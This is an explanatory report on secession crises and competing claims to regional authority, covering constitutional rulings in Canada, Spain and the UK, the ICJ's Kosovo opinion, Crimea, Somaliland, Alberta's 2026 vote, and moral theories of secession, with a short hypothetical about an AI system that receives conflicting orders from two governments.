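# Secession crises and competing claims over regional authority

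## What is a secession crisis?

Secession is the withdrawal of a region from a state, either to form a new state or to join another. A secession crisis is the period in which the region's government and the state's government both claim to rule the same territory and give orders to the same people. It can last from an afternoon to several decades. During that time, police officers, tax clerks, bank managers and power engineers must decide whose instructions to follow, often before any court or foreign government has given an answer they can rely on.

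The central state is the existing state and its government, such as Spain in the case of Catalonia or Iraq in the case of the Kurdistan Region. A seceding region may want to become a separate state, as Norway did when it left Sweden in 1905, or to join another state. Crimea's leaders declared independence from Ukraine in 2014 to join Russia, while Russian troops were on the peninsula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* calls secession "irredentist" when it aims at merger with a neighbour, and it distinguishes both kinds of secession from other ways in which states break up. In a secession, a region leaves on its own initiative and the old state continues without it. That did not happen when Czechoslovakia's leaders agreed to divide the entire country, when Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union partitioned Poland, or when Malaysia expelled Singapore.

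Much depends on whether the central state consents. It can consent through negotiation, as it did with Norway, or through a constitutional procedure, though ConstitutionNet's *Secession* distinguishes constitutions that allow secession from those that prohibit it and those that don't mention it. One route to consent is an agreed referendum, a vote on independence whose legal basis and rules both governments accept beforehand, such as Scotland's in 2014. Alberta's vote in October 2026 was an earlier step, since it asked whether the province should stay in Canada or pursue a binding referendum on leaving. About 75 percent chose to stay and just under 25 percent chose the binding referendum, according to the preliminary results in BNN Bloomberg's *'I will honour this mandate'* (2026). A win for the binding referendum would have begun a process, according to ABC News' *Alberta voters reject a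 move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026), but would not have immediately taken Alberta out of Canada.

A unilateral declaration of independence is one made without the central state's consent. The Catalan parliament passed one on 27 October 2017. On the same day, the Spanish Senate approved direct rule, under which the central state governs a region in place of the region's own ministers. Catalan civil servants therefore faced conflicting claims about whether Catalonia was now a republic or their ministries would be run from Madrid.

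Some declarations of independence succeed only in part. Somaliland broke away from Somalia in 1991 and has governed most of the territory it claims ever since, but allAfrica's *Somalie* (2026) reported that Israel was still the only country to recognise it in October 2026. Somaliland is therefore a de facto state, a body that governs a territory as a state does but that few or no other states recognise. Kosienkowski's *Four Problems of De Facto State Studies* quotes a 1998 definition by the political scientist Scott Pegg, which requires effective control "for a significant time" and a wish for full independence and wide recognition. Scholars have argued over the details, and the paper reports that no later definition has won broad acceptance. Under Pegg's time condition, a region whose parliament declared independence last night is not yet a de facto state, and it may never become one.

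Recognition is a state's formal acceptance that another body is a state or the government of one. Israel recognised Somaliland on 26 December 2025, according to Idaan (2026), *ANTICIPATION DEFICIT*. A leader's favourable remarks are not recognition. At a rally in Ohio on 12 October 2026, Donald Trump called Somaliland "a totally different country", but allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026) noted that the remark came in a passage on domestic politics and immigration and announced nothing. Six weeks later, the United States reaffirmed Somalia's sovereignty, including over Somaliland, according to Garowe Online's *U.S. Reaffirms Recognition of Somalia's Sovereignty, Including Somaliland* (2026).

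### Law, control and legitimacy

Legal authority is the power to give binding orders under a stated body of law. The body of law must be stated because each government in a secession crisis can usually cite one. Effective control is the ability to have orders carried out in a territory, lawfully or not. Legitimacy is the moral justification of a claim to rule, and a government can have it without legal authority or effective control.

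Take a traffic officer in Hargeisa, Somaliland's capital. Under Somali law, and in the view of nearly every foreign government, legal authority over her city lies with Mogadishu. Effective control lies with the government in Hargeisa, which pays her, and a new order from Mogadishu would not alter her shift. (Somaliland's own constitution also gives Hargeisa legal authority, but that constitution is part of what Mogadishu disputes.)

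Which of the two governments is legitimate depends on a moral theory of secession, and the theories conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, remedial theories allow a region to leave unilaterally only as a last resort against serious and persistent injustice, so a remedial theorist would look at what the Somali state did to people in the north before 1991. Under plebiscitary theories, the right to secede depends on whether a majority in the territory wants its own state and could run one competently. Under ascriptivist theories, it depends on whether the inhabitants are a nation or a distinct people. Facts about Somaliland's law and police therefore can't settle alone which government ought to rule there.

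The word "legitimacy" also has a descriptive use. For the sociologist Max Weber, a regime was legitimate if its people believed in it, whereas most philosophers ask whether that belief is justified; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains both senses. This report uses the philosophers' moral sense, but belief still matters a great deal in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes a de facto authority as one that keeps order and secures general obedience because many of its subjects, or some important subset such as state officials, think it has the right to rule. If that is correct, officials' own decisions about whom to obey are a large part of what puts one government or the other in control of a contested region.

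Thomas Hobbes held that a ruler who protects people is legitimate, which leaves no gap between control and legitimacy. Most later writers require more than protection, and consent is the obvious candidate, but it is unusually hard to establish in a contested region. John Locke thought people could consent tacitly, and one version of this idea treats continued residence as consent to the local laws. David Hume replied that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep does not consent to the captain's rule by declining to jump into the sea. In a secession crisis, residence is even weaker evidence of consent because both governments claim the same territory, so each can count the same family as consenting. Lea Brilmayer objects that silence can count as agreement when the chairman of a board meeting asks for objections, but not when a window washer does. In a secession crisis, the two governments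 dispute which of them has the chairman's authority.

### Permission to coerce and the right to command

People who argue about secession often say that a government "has the right" to act, which can mean two different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on authority distinguishes a liberty to rule from a power to impose duties. A government with a liberty to rule is justified in issuing directives and enforcing them by force, even if no one has a duty to obey or to keep out of its way. If it has the power to impose duties, it can give a police officer a new moral obligation by ordering her to act. A government with a full right to rule has both, and its subjects also owe it a duty to respect its rule.

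Two governments could both be justified in enforcing their orders without either being owed obedience, just as two people who spot the same coin on the pavement are both free to pick it up and neither has to step aside for the other. An officer who received conflicting orders from these governments and ignored one of them would not wrong it. If instead one government has the power to impose duties, the officer who ignores it fails in an obligation. If both somehow had that power, she could not meet all her obligations whatever she did.

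Arguments about secession itself contain the same ambiguity. A region may be morally permitted to leave while the central state remains morally permitted to stop it. Only a claim-right to secede would oblige the central state not to interfere. So an argument that a declaration of independence was justified does not by itself show that a police officer, a bank or a neighbouring country had to honour it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on secession, philosophers rarely draw this distinction.

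Most theorists hold that an order from a legitimate authority binds because of its source, whatever its content. This normally saves effort, since a clerk can check the signature and carry out the order. But it also makes these disputes hard for subordinates to settle, because when the source's authority is in dispute, the clerk can't tell from the order whether it binds her. An order's content can still matter, however. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority's orders displace only some of a person's other reasons, so a manager's instruction can override an employee's view about efficiency without overriding the objection that the task is dangerous or immoral.

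### Who receives the orders

Conflicting orders reach three groups of people, whose positions differ mainly in who employs them and what they stand to lose.

Central bodies stationed in the region include army garrisons, customs posts and local branches of the national tax office. The capital pays and promotes their staff, so their chain of command is formally clear. But the staff may be few, far from reinforcement, and living among neighbours who now regard them as agents of a foreign power. Some will also have grown up in the region and sympathise with it.

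The region's own bodies are its ministries, schools, hospitals and, in many places, its police, and they answer to regional ministers day to day. But those ministers usually get their powers from the central state's constitution, and a regional police officer may have sworn to uphold that constitution, which the regional government now wants to leave. She probably never had to rank her two loyalties before, because they had not conflicted.

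Outsiders are companies, banks, airlines, foreign suppliers and international organisations. Neither government employs them, though both may license them, tax them or hold their property. When Baghdad told foreign airlines to stop flying to the Kurdistan Region after its independence vote in September 2017, the airlines had to weigh Iraq's control of its airspace against their business in Erbil. Outsiders' moral position also differs from that of officials. Foreign powers can have a duty not to interfere with a legitimate state without having a duty to obey it, and a foreign company with no staff in the region arguably owes no more than that.

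### A power grid with two governments

A hypothetical AI system falls into all three groups. It dispatches electricity for a region of a larger country, deciding from minute to minute which power stations run and how hard, so that supply matches demand. It also pays the region's benefits, checking who is entitled to a pension or unemployment support and sending the money. The regional government licenses the system. The central state hosts it in its own data centre and so has custody of the machines. A foreign firm makes it and supplies its updates. Until now nobody has had to ask who its operator is, meaning the body that deploys it and gives it its tasks.

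One morning, after the regional parliament has declared independence and the central government has announced direct rule, the system receives conflicting orders. The regional energy minister tells it to cancel every central official's access, while the capital's newly appointed administrator tells it to cancel every regional official's. Both have valid credentials, and each cites a law that makes the other's order void. Meanwhile, electricity demand will peak that evening as usual, and pensions are due.

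This goes beyond what power companies were doing in the autumn of 2026. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found that they were using AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, and that wider use was held back partly because nobody could audit the results. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Both governments would badly want that record after a morning like the one above. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reported that the US Department of Energy is paying for AI tools that help manage grid operations and support grid operators in real time, so practice may move closer to the example.

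If human staff got the same two orders, some would obey the region, some would obey the capital, and many would stall, ask for the order in writing or go home. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* treats this kind of refusal and delay as a safeguard. It cites the South Korean commanders who refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024, and warns that as AI replaces officials and soldiers, nobody will be left to refuse or stall. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) similarly argues that security forces' discretion to refuse orders is one of the things that keeps a government responsive to the people it rules. Anthropic wants its Claude models to provide the same safeguard. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power has always needed, and to refuse to take part.

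Designers can build systems that refuse some commands, but *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out that people disagree about which ones. A secession crisis is close to the worst case for that disagreement. Anthropic's historical argument relies on people refusing to go along with clearly illegitimate actions, but in a secession crisis each government regards the other's orders as illegitimate, and sincere, well-informed people support each side.

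The system also differs from human staff in scale, however good its judgement is. When ten thousand clerks and engineers decide separately, control of the region rarely passes to one government in a morning, and the delay leaves time to negotiate. If a single system runs both the grid and the benefit rolls and carries out either government's order, the other loses access to both within seconds.

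## What does the law say when a region declares independence?

Courts usually test a declaration of independence first against the constitution of the state the region wants to leave. Spain's constitution is based on the "indissoluble unity" of the nation and places sovereignty in the Spanish people as a whole, so no region can lawfully leave by its own decision. Canada's has no clause on secession. Ethiopia's 1995 constitution grants every "nation, nationality and people" an unconditional right to secede.

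Even in Ethiopia, a declaration of independence doesn't transfer legal authority. Two-thirds of the legislature of the group seeking to leave must first vote for secession. The federal government then has three years to organise a referendum. If a majority votes yes, the federal government hands over its powers and the two sides divide the assets. Federal authority in the region continues until that handover. No group has completed the procedure. Nevis, the smaller island in the federation of St Kitts and Nevis, held a referendum under a comparable clause in 1998. About 62 percent of voters chose independence, short of the two-thirds the constitution required.

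A constitution can be read as banning secession even if it doesn't expressly do so. Garrido-Muñoz (2018), in *Prime Minister v. Parliament of Catalonia*, cites two courts that read their constitutions this way, the US Supreme Court in *Texas v. White* (1869) and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in a 2016 decision concerning Bavaria.

### Canada's duty to negotiate

Canada's constitution does not mention secession, and its Supreme Court interpreted that omission differently. In 1995 Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by about one percentage point. The federal government then asked the court whether Quebec could secede unilaterally under the constitution, whether it could under international law, and which would prevail if the two conflicted. Quebec's government refused to take part, so the court appointed a lawyer to argue the other side.

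In *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998), the Supreme Court of Canada reasoned that a province's departure would change how Canadian territory is governed, so it would require a constitutional amendment, which in turn requires negotiation. The judges used "unilateral" to mean leaving without negotiating first. Quebec could propose secession but could not complete it alone, and a referendum result, however large the majority, would have no legal effect of its own.

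The judges also said that if a clear majority of Quebecers answered a clear question in favour of secession, the federal government and the other provinces would have a constitutional duty to negotiate. Neither the federal nor the Quebec government had wanted this in full. The judges derived the duty, which no clause states, from four principles underlying the constitution: federalism, democracy, constitutionalism and the rule of law, and respect for minorities. Because none of the four overrides the others, Quebec could not treat independence as settled and negotiate only the logistics, and the rest of Canada could not ignore the vote.

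The judges said that courts would not supervise the negotiations, and they left politicians to decide what counts as a clear majority and a clear question. Parliament later passed the Clarity Act on this point. The judges accepted that talks conducted in good faith might fail, but declined to say what would happen then. The only sanction they described was indirect. Foreign governments would be readier to recognise a Quebec that had negotiated properly with an intransigent Canada than one that had not tried. The duty to negotiate also falls on governments, so a yes vote would not itself have changed the legal superiors of tax clerks and police officers in Quebec.

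### Catalonia and Scotland

In January 2013 the Catalan parliament declared the Catalan people sovereign and claimed for them a "right to decide" their future. In March 2014 Spain's Constitutional Court struck out the claim to sovereignty, since the constitution gives sovereignty to the Spanish people alone. It let the right to decide stand as a political aspiration that Catalans could pursue by amending the constitution, and it held that every part of the constitution can be amended, including its provision on the unity of Spain. Spanish law therefore contains a route to Catalan independence, but that route depends on institutions in which Catalans are a minority.

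Ferreres Comella (2014), in *The Spanish Constitutional Court Confronts Catalonia's 'Right to Decide'*, doubts that the court could separate the right to decide from the claim of sovereignty, because the declaration had derived one from the other. He also criticises the court's use of the Quebec ruling. The Canadian judges had denied that Quebec could secede unilaterally, but never questioned the legality of the votes it had organised unilaterally in 1980 and 1995. The Spanish judges cited them while holding that a region may not even call such a vote unilaterally. Officials in Spain can therefore break the law by organising a vote, even before any attempt to secede.

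On 6 September 2017, the Catalan parliament passed a law for a binding referendum on 1 October. If yes votes outnumbered no votes, whatever the turnout, parliament would declare independence within two days of the official result. The legislators gave the law precedence over any conflicting rule and promised its protection to all authorities and persons who took part in the vote. The next day, at the Spanish prime minister's request, the Constitutional Court suspended the law. It also ordered that officials be personally notified of their duty to block any attempt to evade the suspension, and warned that disobedience could bring criminal charges.

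The full judgment, number 114/2017, came on 17 October, more than two weeks after the vote. It held that no people within Spain has a right to secede unilaterally. On 31 October, the Tribunal Constitucional's *Sentencia 122/2017* (2017) annulled the decree that had called the referendum. On 8 November, the court's *Sentencia 124/2017* (2017) annulled a second Catalan law, which was meant to give the new republic a provisional legal order. The judges had already suspended the decree and this second law in September. For a Catalan civil servant, the suspensions mattered more than the judgments, because all three judgments came after the vote.

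Scotland's government avoided that position by asking a court before holding a vote. In 2022 it drafted a bill for a second independence referendum, and its senior law officer, the Lord Advocate, asked the UK Supreme Court whether the Scottish Parliament could pass it. The Scottish Parliament may not legislate on reserved matters, which include anything that "relates to" the Union of Scotland and England or to the UK Parliament. The Scottish side could argue that an advisory vote would end neither. In *Reference by the Lord Advocate of devolution issues* (2022), the five judges held unanimously that the bill had "more than a loose or consequential connection" with both, because even an advisory vote would have important political consequences. The 2014 referendum had been lawful because London had temporarily changed the list of reserved matters. It was unwilling to do so again in 2022, and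 the bill went no further.

### Alberta's petition in court

The most recent rulings come from Alberta and consider First Nations, whose position the Quebec judges had left aside. In December 2025 Justice Colin Feasby found that a proposed question on independence would breach constitutional rights, including treaty rights of First Nations, and could not proceed under the petition law of the time. The provincial government was already changing that law, and the new version let the separatists apply again. They reported gathering almost 302,000 signatures, but in May 2026 Justice Shaina Leonard threw out the second petition. According to Farrell (2026), in *Alberta files appeal on court decision to throw out separatist referendum petition*, Leonard found that provincial law did not allow the petition and that the province had neglected its duty to consult First Nations.

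The ruling may be overturned on appeal. At a hearing in June, the appeal judge Alice Woolley said that parts of it made her uneasy, including its reading of the amended law (Farrell, 2026, *Alberta judge concerned about parts of ruling that threw out separatist petition*). She then allowed officials to verify the signatures while the appeals went on (Farrell, 2026, *Alberta separatists gain partial court win, referendum petition to be verified*). The October vote went ahead on a different question, and five days later Premier Danielle Smith said that the province's appeal over the duty to consult would proceed (Hunt, 2026, *We think there were errors made in law*).

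In 1998 the Supreme Court avoided ruling on how secession would affect Indigenous peoples, since Quebec had no right to secede unilaterally and negotiators would have to take Indigenous interests into account. If Leonard's ruling stands, a province may have to consult Indigenous peoples much earlier, before a petition for a vote can circulate.

### Self-determination and the Kosovo opinion

Secessionists who lose under domestic law usually turn to international law, especially the right of peoples to self-determination. UN treaties grant that right to "all peoples", but no treaty defines a people. The Canadian judges thought they could leave the definition open, because even a people normally exercises the right inside an existing state, through its own political, economic and cultural life. They accepted a right to independence for colonies and for peoples under foreign subjugation. They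 also mentioned a third possible case, a people completely shut out of government, but did not decide whether the law recognises it. Quebec was far from all three, since even the lawyer appointed to argue against the federal government conceded that Quebecers were not oppressed, and a Quebecer had been prime minister for close to 40 of the previous 50 years.

To protect territorial integrity, UN declarations on self-determination commonly add that this right does not authorise breaking up a state whose government represents the whole people without discrimination. This wording suggests that a state that does discriminate loses some protection, and advocates of "remedial secession" base much of their case on that reading. Few governments have endorsed it.

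In 2022, the UK Supreme Court rejected the Scottish National Party's argument that self-determination required a narrow reading of London's reserved powers. An analysis published by the American Society of International Law quotes the court as saying, relying on the Quebec ruling, that the principle was "simply not in play here". The Centre on Constitutional Change's *Supreme Court*, however, describes international law on the point as "not at all clear".

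The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, could have made the law on declarations of independence clearer when it considered Kosovo's. Kosovo had been under UN administration since 1999 and declared independence from Serbia on 17 February 2008. At Serbia's request, the UN General Assembly asked the court whether the declaration was "in accordance with international law". In July 2010, the judges advised by ten votes to four that the declaration had not violated international law.

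Supporters of other independence movements welcomed the opinion, but the judges had answered a narrow question. They did not decide whether Kosovo was a state, whether other governments had been right to recognise it, or whether anyone has a right to secede from a state that oppresses them. They noted that the Canadian court had to say whether a right to secede existed, while they had only to decide whether international law prohibited the declaration. They found no prohibition. In the judges' view, territorial integrity governs how states treat one another, so a group inside a state doesn't breach it by declaring independence. The Security Council had condemned some earlier declarations, such as Northern Cyprus's, but the judges said this was because they were connected with unlawful force or other grave violations.

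The judges also considered whether the people who signed Kosovo's declaration had acted as public officials. UN rules limited what Kosovo's provisional institutions could do, and declaring independence was hard to fit within those limits. The judges concluded that the signatories had acted as representatives of Kosovo's people, not as those institutions, so the limits did not apply to them. Judge Peter Tomka, who voted against, thought this explanation was constructed after the event. In 2017 the Catalan parliament also presented itself as the representative of a sovereign people, but Spanish judges held that its referendum law had therefore lost the presumption of validity that ordinary legislation enjoys.

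### Force, and the passage of time

Crimea's parliament cited the Kosovo opinion when it declared independence on 11 March 2014. Russian troops already controlled the peninsula, which put the declaration much closer to those the Security Council had condemned. When one state takes territory from another by force, other states must not recognise the result as lawful. The General Assembly stated this rule in its 1970 declaration on friendly relations. In 2001 the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts statements of the law, added that states must not help to maintain such a situation. On 27 March 2014 the General Assembly voted 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, to call on governments not to recognise any change in Crimea's status.

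This duty is different from the ordinary reluctance to recognise new states. Most governments withhold recognition from Somaliland, but they do so by choice. Somalia can object that recognition infringes its territorial integrity, yet nobody argues that a foreign army created Somaliland. A government that recognised Russia's annexation of Crimea would breach a duty of its own, whatever it thought of the wishes of the people who live there. (The duty has limits: the International Court of Justice held in 1971 that it should not cost residents the registration of their births, deaths and marriages.)

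Where no foreign army is involved, lasting control can eventually change a region's legal status. Quebec's advocate had argued that if a province succeeded in governing itself, its independence would become valid under international law. The Canadian judges agreed that this might happen, and compared it with property law, under which a squatter can become the owner if the true owner fails to act for long enough. But they held that recognition after a successful secession doesn't create a right to secede or make the original act lawful at the time. Bangladesh declared independence from Pakistan in March 1971 and won its war that December, and Pakistan recognised it in 1974. Nobody disputes its legal authority in Dhaka today, but a clerk working there in the spring of 1971 had no legal assurance that it would be accepted.

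An unlawful annexation does not always become lawful with time. The Soviet Union governed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania for most of the half-century after it annexed them in 1940, but the United States, among others, never accepted the annexation as lawful. When the three regained independence in 1991, they could describe this as restoring states that had never legally ceased to exist.

### Is there a moral right to secede?

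None of these rulings was meant to establish whether a region ought to be free to leave. The American philosopher Allen Buchanan gave the best-known argument for secession as a remedy for injustice in *Secession* (1991) and *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004). In the later book, secession by consent requires no grievance, but a group gains a unilateral right to leave only as a last resort, if the state violates the basic human rights of the group's members on a large scale, took the territory unjustly, or persistently breaks an agreement on self-government.

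Catalonia is a hard case for the third condition. In 2010 the Constitutional Court struck down parts of a Catalan autonomy statute that 74 percent of voters had approved, on a turnout of about 49 percent. Many Catalans regarded the statute as a pact that the ruling had broken. Ferreres Comella points out that the judges upheld most of the challenged articles and left lawful ways to achieve most of the reforms. On that account, Catalonia's grievance falls well short of what Buchanan requires.

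Critics object that a remedial theory ignores a peaceful majority that just wants its own state. Sweden was not persecuting Norwegians in 1905, yet few people now think that Norway needed Sweden's permission to leave. Christopher Wellman, who defends a wider right in *A Theory of Secession* (2005), compares this with divorce, which most people no longer think should require proof of abuse. Buchanan replies that he is choosing a rule for international institutions, which must consider how governments would react to it. If any regional majority could leave at will, central governments would have a reason to deny regions autonomy, and regional leaders could extract concessions by threatening to go. Under a remedial rule, a state keeps its territory by treating people justly. His argument depends on this prediction about incentives, for which the evidence is mixed. Britain gave Scotland more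 powers after the 2014 independence vote, although those powers could make a later departure easier.

Wellman's view is a primary-right theory, which holds that a group can justifiably secede without having suffered an injustice. The philosopher Harry Beran defended the plebiscitary version, which relies on a majority vote, but someone must first draw a boundary to decide who votes, and that boundary may determine the result. Days before Quebec's 1995 referendum, the Cree of northern Quebec held their own, and about 96 percent voted to stay with Canada. Beran accepts that a minority that is a majority in part of a seceding region may leave it in turn, down to the point where a territory could no longer function as a state. This principle addresses the Cree's situation, but it does much less for a minority spread throughout a city, because its members end up in the new country wherever the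 boundary is drawn.

### What an official with two orders can learn

An official can usually determine from domestic law, often quickly, which of two conflicting orders is lawful within the existing state. She should look for a court's suspension order or a formal transfer of powers. A referendum result neither suspends an order nor transfers powers, and in Canada even an overwhelming one would only have obliged governments to negotiate. But the courts that decide which order is lawful belong to one of the two claimants. In Catalonia, legislators had promised to protect people who helped with the vote, and the Constitutional Court had threatened those people with prosecution. Whether either could follow through depended on which government would still control the courts a year later.

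International law gives less help to an official who receives conflicting orders from the two governments. The International Court of Justice found that Kosovo's declaration of independence did not violate international law, but that does not make a new government's orders binding on anyone. If the region succeeds, its own courts will probably treat her obedience to the new government as lawful, but recognition from abroad will not change what the law was on the day she acted. The law is clearer when a foreign army backs one side's orders. In Crimea in March 2014, both Ukrainian and international law supported an official who followed Ukraine's orders, though this may have given her little protection with Russian soldiers present.

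A clear legal answer can still be unjust. In the early 1990s, Serbian law clearly gave Belgrade control of Kosovo's schools, and Belgrade dismissed Albanian teachers who rejected its curriculum. Thousands of them went on teaching in private houses. Any Serbian court would have ruled that they were breaking the law, but on Buchanan's theory they had a strong case that Belgrade had lost its moral claim to their obedience.

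## How do a region and a state agree on an independence vote?

In May 2011 the Scottish National Party (SNP) won a majority in the Scottish Parliament after promising a referendum on independence. Scottish ministers argued that the parliament could hold an advisory vote under its existing powers, but the UK government disagreed. Prime Minister David Cameron and First Minister Alex Salmond negotiated without either side going to court, and on 15 October 2012 they signed the *Agreement between the United Kingdom Government and the Scottish Government*, known as the Edinburgh Agreement.

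Salmond and Cameron each got part of what they wanted. Salmond had been open to a third option on the ballot, more powers for Scotland inside the UK, which was popular in the polls. Cameron insisted on a single question about independence and a deadline for the vote. In return, the Scottish Parliament would choose the date, the wording and the electorate, and it later gave 16- and 17-year-olds the vote. These concessions seemed to carry little risk for Cameron, since polls at the time put support for independence at about a third.

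### From the agreement to the ballot

The agreement on Scotland's referendum consisted of a one-page agreement, a memorandum of 30 paragraphs, and a draft Order under section 30 of the Scotland Act 1998, according to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The Agreement on a referendum on independence for Scotland*. Only the Order would have the force of law. Section 30 lets the UK government change the list of reserved matters if both parliaments approve. McHarg's *The Referendum* describes the Order as a temporary, conditional exception to the reservation of the Union. The vote had to take place before the end of 2014, with one question, on a day when no other Scottish poll was due. The Order took effect in February 2013 and lapsed at the end of 2014, so the Scottish government could not rely on it when it went to the UK Supreme Court in 2022.

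The Scottish government first proposed to ask, "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" Under the agreement, it had to send its wording to the Electoral Commission, the UK's independent elections regulator, which tested it on members of the public. The commission found that "Do you agree" nudged people towards Yes, and in January 2013 it recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?" Scottish ministers accepted this advice, although the agreement only obliged them to respond to it.

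The campaign rules largely copied those for UK-wide referendums. The two lead campaigns, Yes Scotland and Better Together, could each spend up to £1.5 million in the final 16 weeks. Each could send one leaflet free to every household or voter, and only they could make campaign broadcasts. The commission regulated spending and donations, while Scottish returning officers ran the poll and the count.

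Both governments also agreed not to publish material relevant to the vote in the 28 days before it, but this became legally binding only on Scottish ministers. Two days before the vote, Cameron and the leaders of the two other main UK parties promised extensive new powers for the Scottish Parliament on the front page of the *Daily Record*. Scottish ministers complained that this broke the agreement, but the three had signed as party leaders, and no court could have enforced the UK government's commitment anyway.

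Scotland voted against independence on 18 September 2014 by 2,001,926 votes to 1,617,989, or 55.3 percent to 44.7, on a turnout of 84.6 percent. Salmond accepted the result the next morning and announced that he would resign.

### Whom did Scotland's civil servants answer to?

England, Scotland and Wales share one civil service, so the officials who worked for Salmond and those who worked for Cameron were all formally employed by the Crown. Under the Civil Service Code, however, officials in the Scottish government served Scottish ministers, including on independence, while staff in Scotland's tax offices and job centres served UK ministers. Two civil servants in neighbouring Glasgow offices could therefore properly spend 2013 preparing opposite cases on independence.

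Scottish officials drafted *Scotland's Future*, the 670-page white paper that made the case for independence in November 2013. In London, Treasury and other officials wrote a long series of papers on the costs of leaving. Sir Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, advised against sharing the pound with an independent Scotland, and in February 2014 the UK government published his advice, which was very unusual. In March 2015, a House of Commons committee found that parts of the white paper had promoted the SNP's party programme at public expense, and that publishing Macpherson's advice had damaged the perception that he was impartial.

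These complaints concern propriety. The officials knew throughout whose orders to follow, because the two governments were competing for votes, not staff.

### What would have followed a Yes vote?

The Electoral Commission had asked the two governments to tell voters jointly what would happen after either result. They agreed on a short statement, which the commission printed in its voting guide. According to the statement, if more people voted Yes than No, Scotland would become independent, but only after negotiations, and would remain part of the UK until then. A Yes vote would therefore not have immediately changed who officials in Scotland answered to.

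Beyond that, the governments disagreed. The Scottish government planned for independence on 24 March 2016, 18 months after the vote. UK ministers never accepted that date. They refused to negotiate terms before the vote and said that they were making no contingency plans for a Yes vote. They also argued that the rest of the UK would be the continuing state and would keep institutions such as the Bank of England, which Scottish ministers regarded as a shared asset.

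The most heated argument was about the currency. The Scottish government wanted a formal union in which both countries would share the pound and its central bank. In February 2014 the chancellor, George Osborne, ruled this out, with the support of his Labour and Liberal Democrat counterparts. Salmond called it a bluff and said that a Scotland denied the pound need not take on a share of the UK's debt. The Treasury had already promised lenders that it would honour all existing UK debt whatever happened. Banks had to plan without knowing who was right. A week before the vote, Royal Bank of Scotland said it would move its legal home to England if Yes won.

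All of Britain's nuclear-armed submarines were based at Faslane, on the Clyde, with their warheads stored nearby at Coulport. The Scottish government wanted them gone by 2020. The UK government had no plan to move them. In an August 2014 study, the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, judged that 2028 was a more realistic date.

Less visible systems were just as closely linked. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions ran the computers that paid benefits in Scotland, and some of its Scottish offices handled claims from England. Scottish ministers proposed to keep sharing the payment system for a transitional period and to maintain a single electricity market across Great Britain, but UK ministers promised neither.

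In the Edinburgh Agreement, the UK Government and Scottish Government settled who would decide on independence, but not how control of anything would pass from one to the other. Its only provision for the aftermath of the vote is paragraph 30, where they undertook to "work together constructively in the light of the outcome, whatever it is".

Settling the terms of separation before Scotland's referendum would have made independence look safer, and the UK government wanted a No vote, so it had a reason to leave them open. Voters therefore had to choose without knowing the terms. After a Yes vote, the riskiest moment would probably have come in March 2016, if the talks had stalled. Only the UK Parliament could lawfully end its own authority over Scotland, so even after an agreed referendum, the Scottish government would have had to accept a delay or declare independence unilaterally.

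### Canada's tests and Alberta's vote

Canada has no equivalent of the Edinburgh Agreement. In the Quebec reference of 1998, the Supreme Court left politicians to decide what counts as a clear question and a clear majority. The federal parliament gave itself that job in the Clarity Act of 2000. When a province publishes a question on secession, the House of Commons has 30 days to judge whether it is clear. A question fails if it asks only for a mandate to negotiate, or if it mixes secession with other options such as a new partnership with Canada. Quebec's questions of 1980 and 1995 might well have failed this test.

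If the province votes to leave, the House judges whether the majority is clear. It must consider the size of the majority among valid votes, the turnout, and anything else it thinks relevant. The Act sets no threshold. If the House finds that either the question or the majority is unclear, the federal government must not negotiate secession.

Voters in Scotland's 2014 referendum knew beforehand that one more Yes than No would be enough. Under Canada's Clarity Act, Quebecers would learn what majority they needed only after the count, from a federal parliament in which other provinces hold most of the seats. Quebec's legislature responded in 2000 with its own law, under which 50 percent plus one vote is enough, and Quebec's Court of Appeal upheld that law in 2021. A 52 percent vote for independence could therefore be enough under Quebec's law but not under the federal one. The Clarity Act also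 sets stricter terms for the handover than anything Cameron and Salmond signed. It bars federal ministers from proposing the constitutional amendment that secession requires until negotiators have addressed debts and assets, borders, Indigenous peoples' claims and minority rights.

Alberta's vote of 19 October 2026 never reached these tests. Voters could choose either for Alberta to stay a province of Canada or for its government to start taking the steps that the constitution requires before a binding vote on separation (Elections Alberta, *Unofficial Results*, 2026).

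The vote was non-binding. Even if the second option had won, the result probably could not have obliged Ottawa to negotiate, since nobody would yet have voted to secede. A later "binding" referendum might have bound Alberta's own government, but under the Quebec ruling it could not by itself have removed Alberta from Canada.

*Alberta referendum official results* (Lavallee-Koenig, 2026) gives the official count as 1,556,316 votes (74.9 percent) to remain and 520,233 (25.1 percent) for the binding referendum, on a turnout of 70.4 percent. In the district of Drayton Valley–Devon, southwest of Edmonton, the separatist option received 45.2 percent. Premier Danielle Smith had urged Albertans to stay (BNN Bloomberg, *Albertans divided on immigration questions after rejecting separation. Live updates*, 2026), so the province and Ottawa never both claimed to be Alberta's rightful government.

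Quebec is more likely to put the Clarity Act to use. The Parti Québécois, which organised the referendums of 1980 and 1995, went into the provincial election of October 2026 promising a third if it took power. In June, *Two Potential Upcoming Canadian Secession Referenda and the Broader Issues they Raise* (Somin, 2026) cited a polling model that gave the party about a 35 percent chance of winning a majority of seats, and polls in which opponents of independence led by roughly two to one. Whoever wins, the Clarity Act is a federal statute that a provincial election cannot change. Any Quebec government that wants a third referendum still faces a conflict between that act, under which the federal parliament claims the right to judge the question and the majority, and a Quebec law that denies parliament that right.

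### What if the central state refuses?

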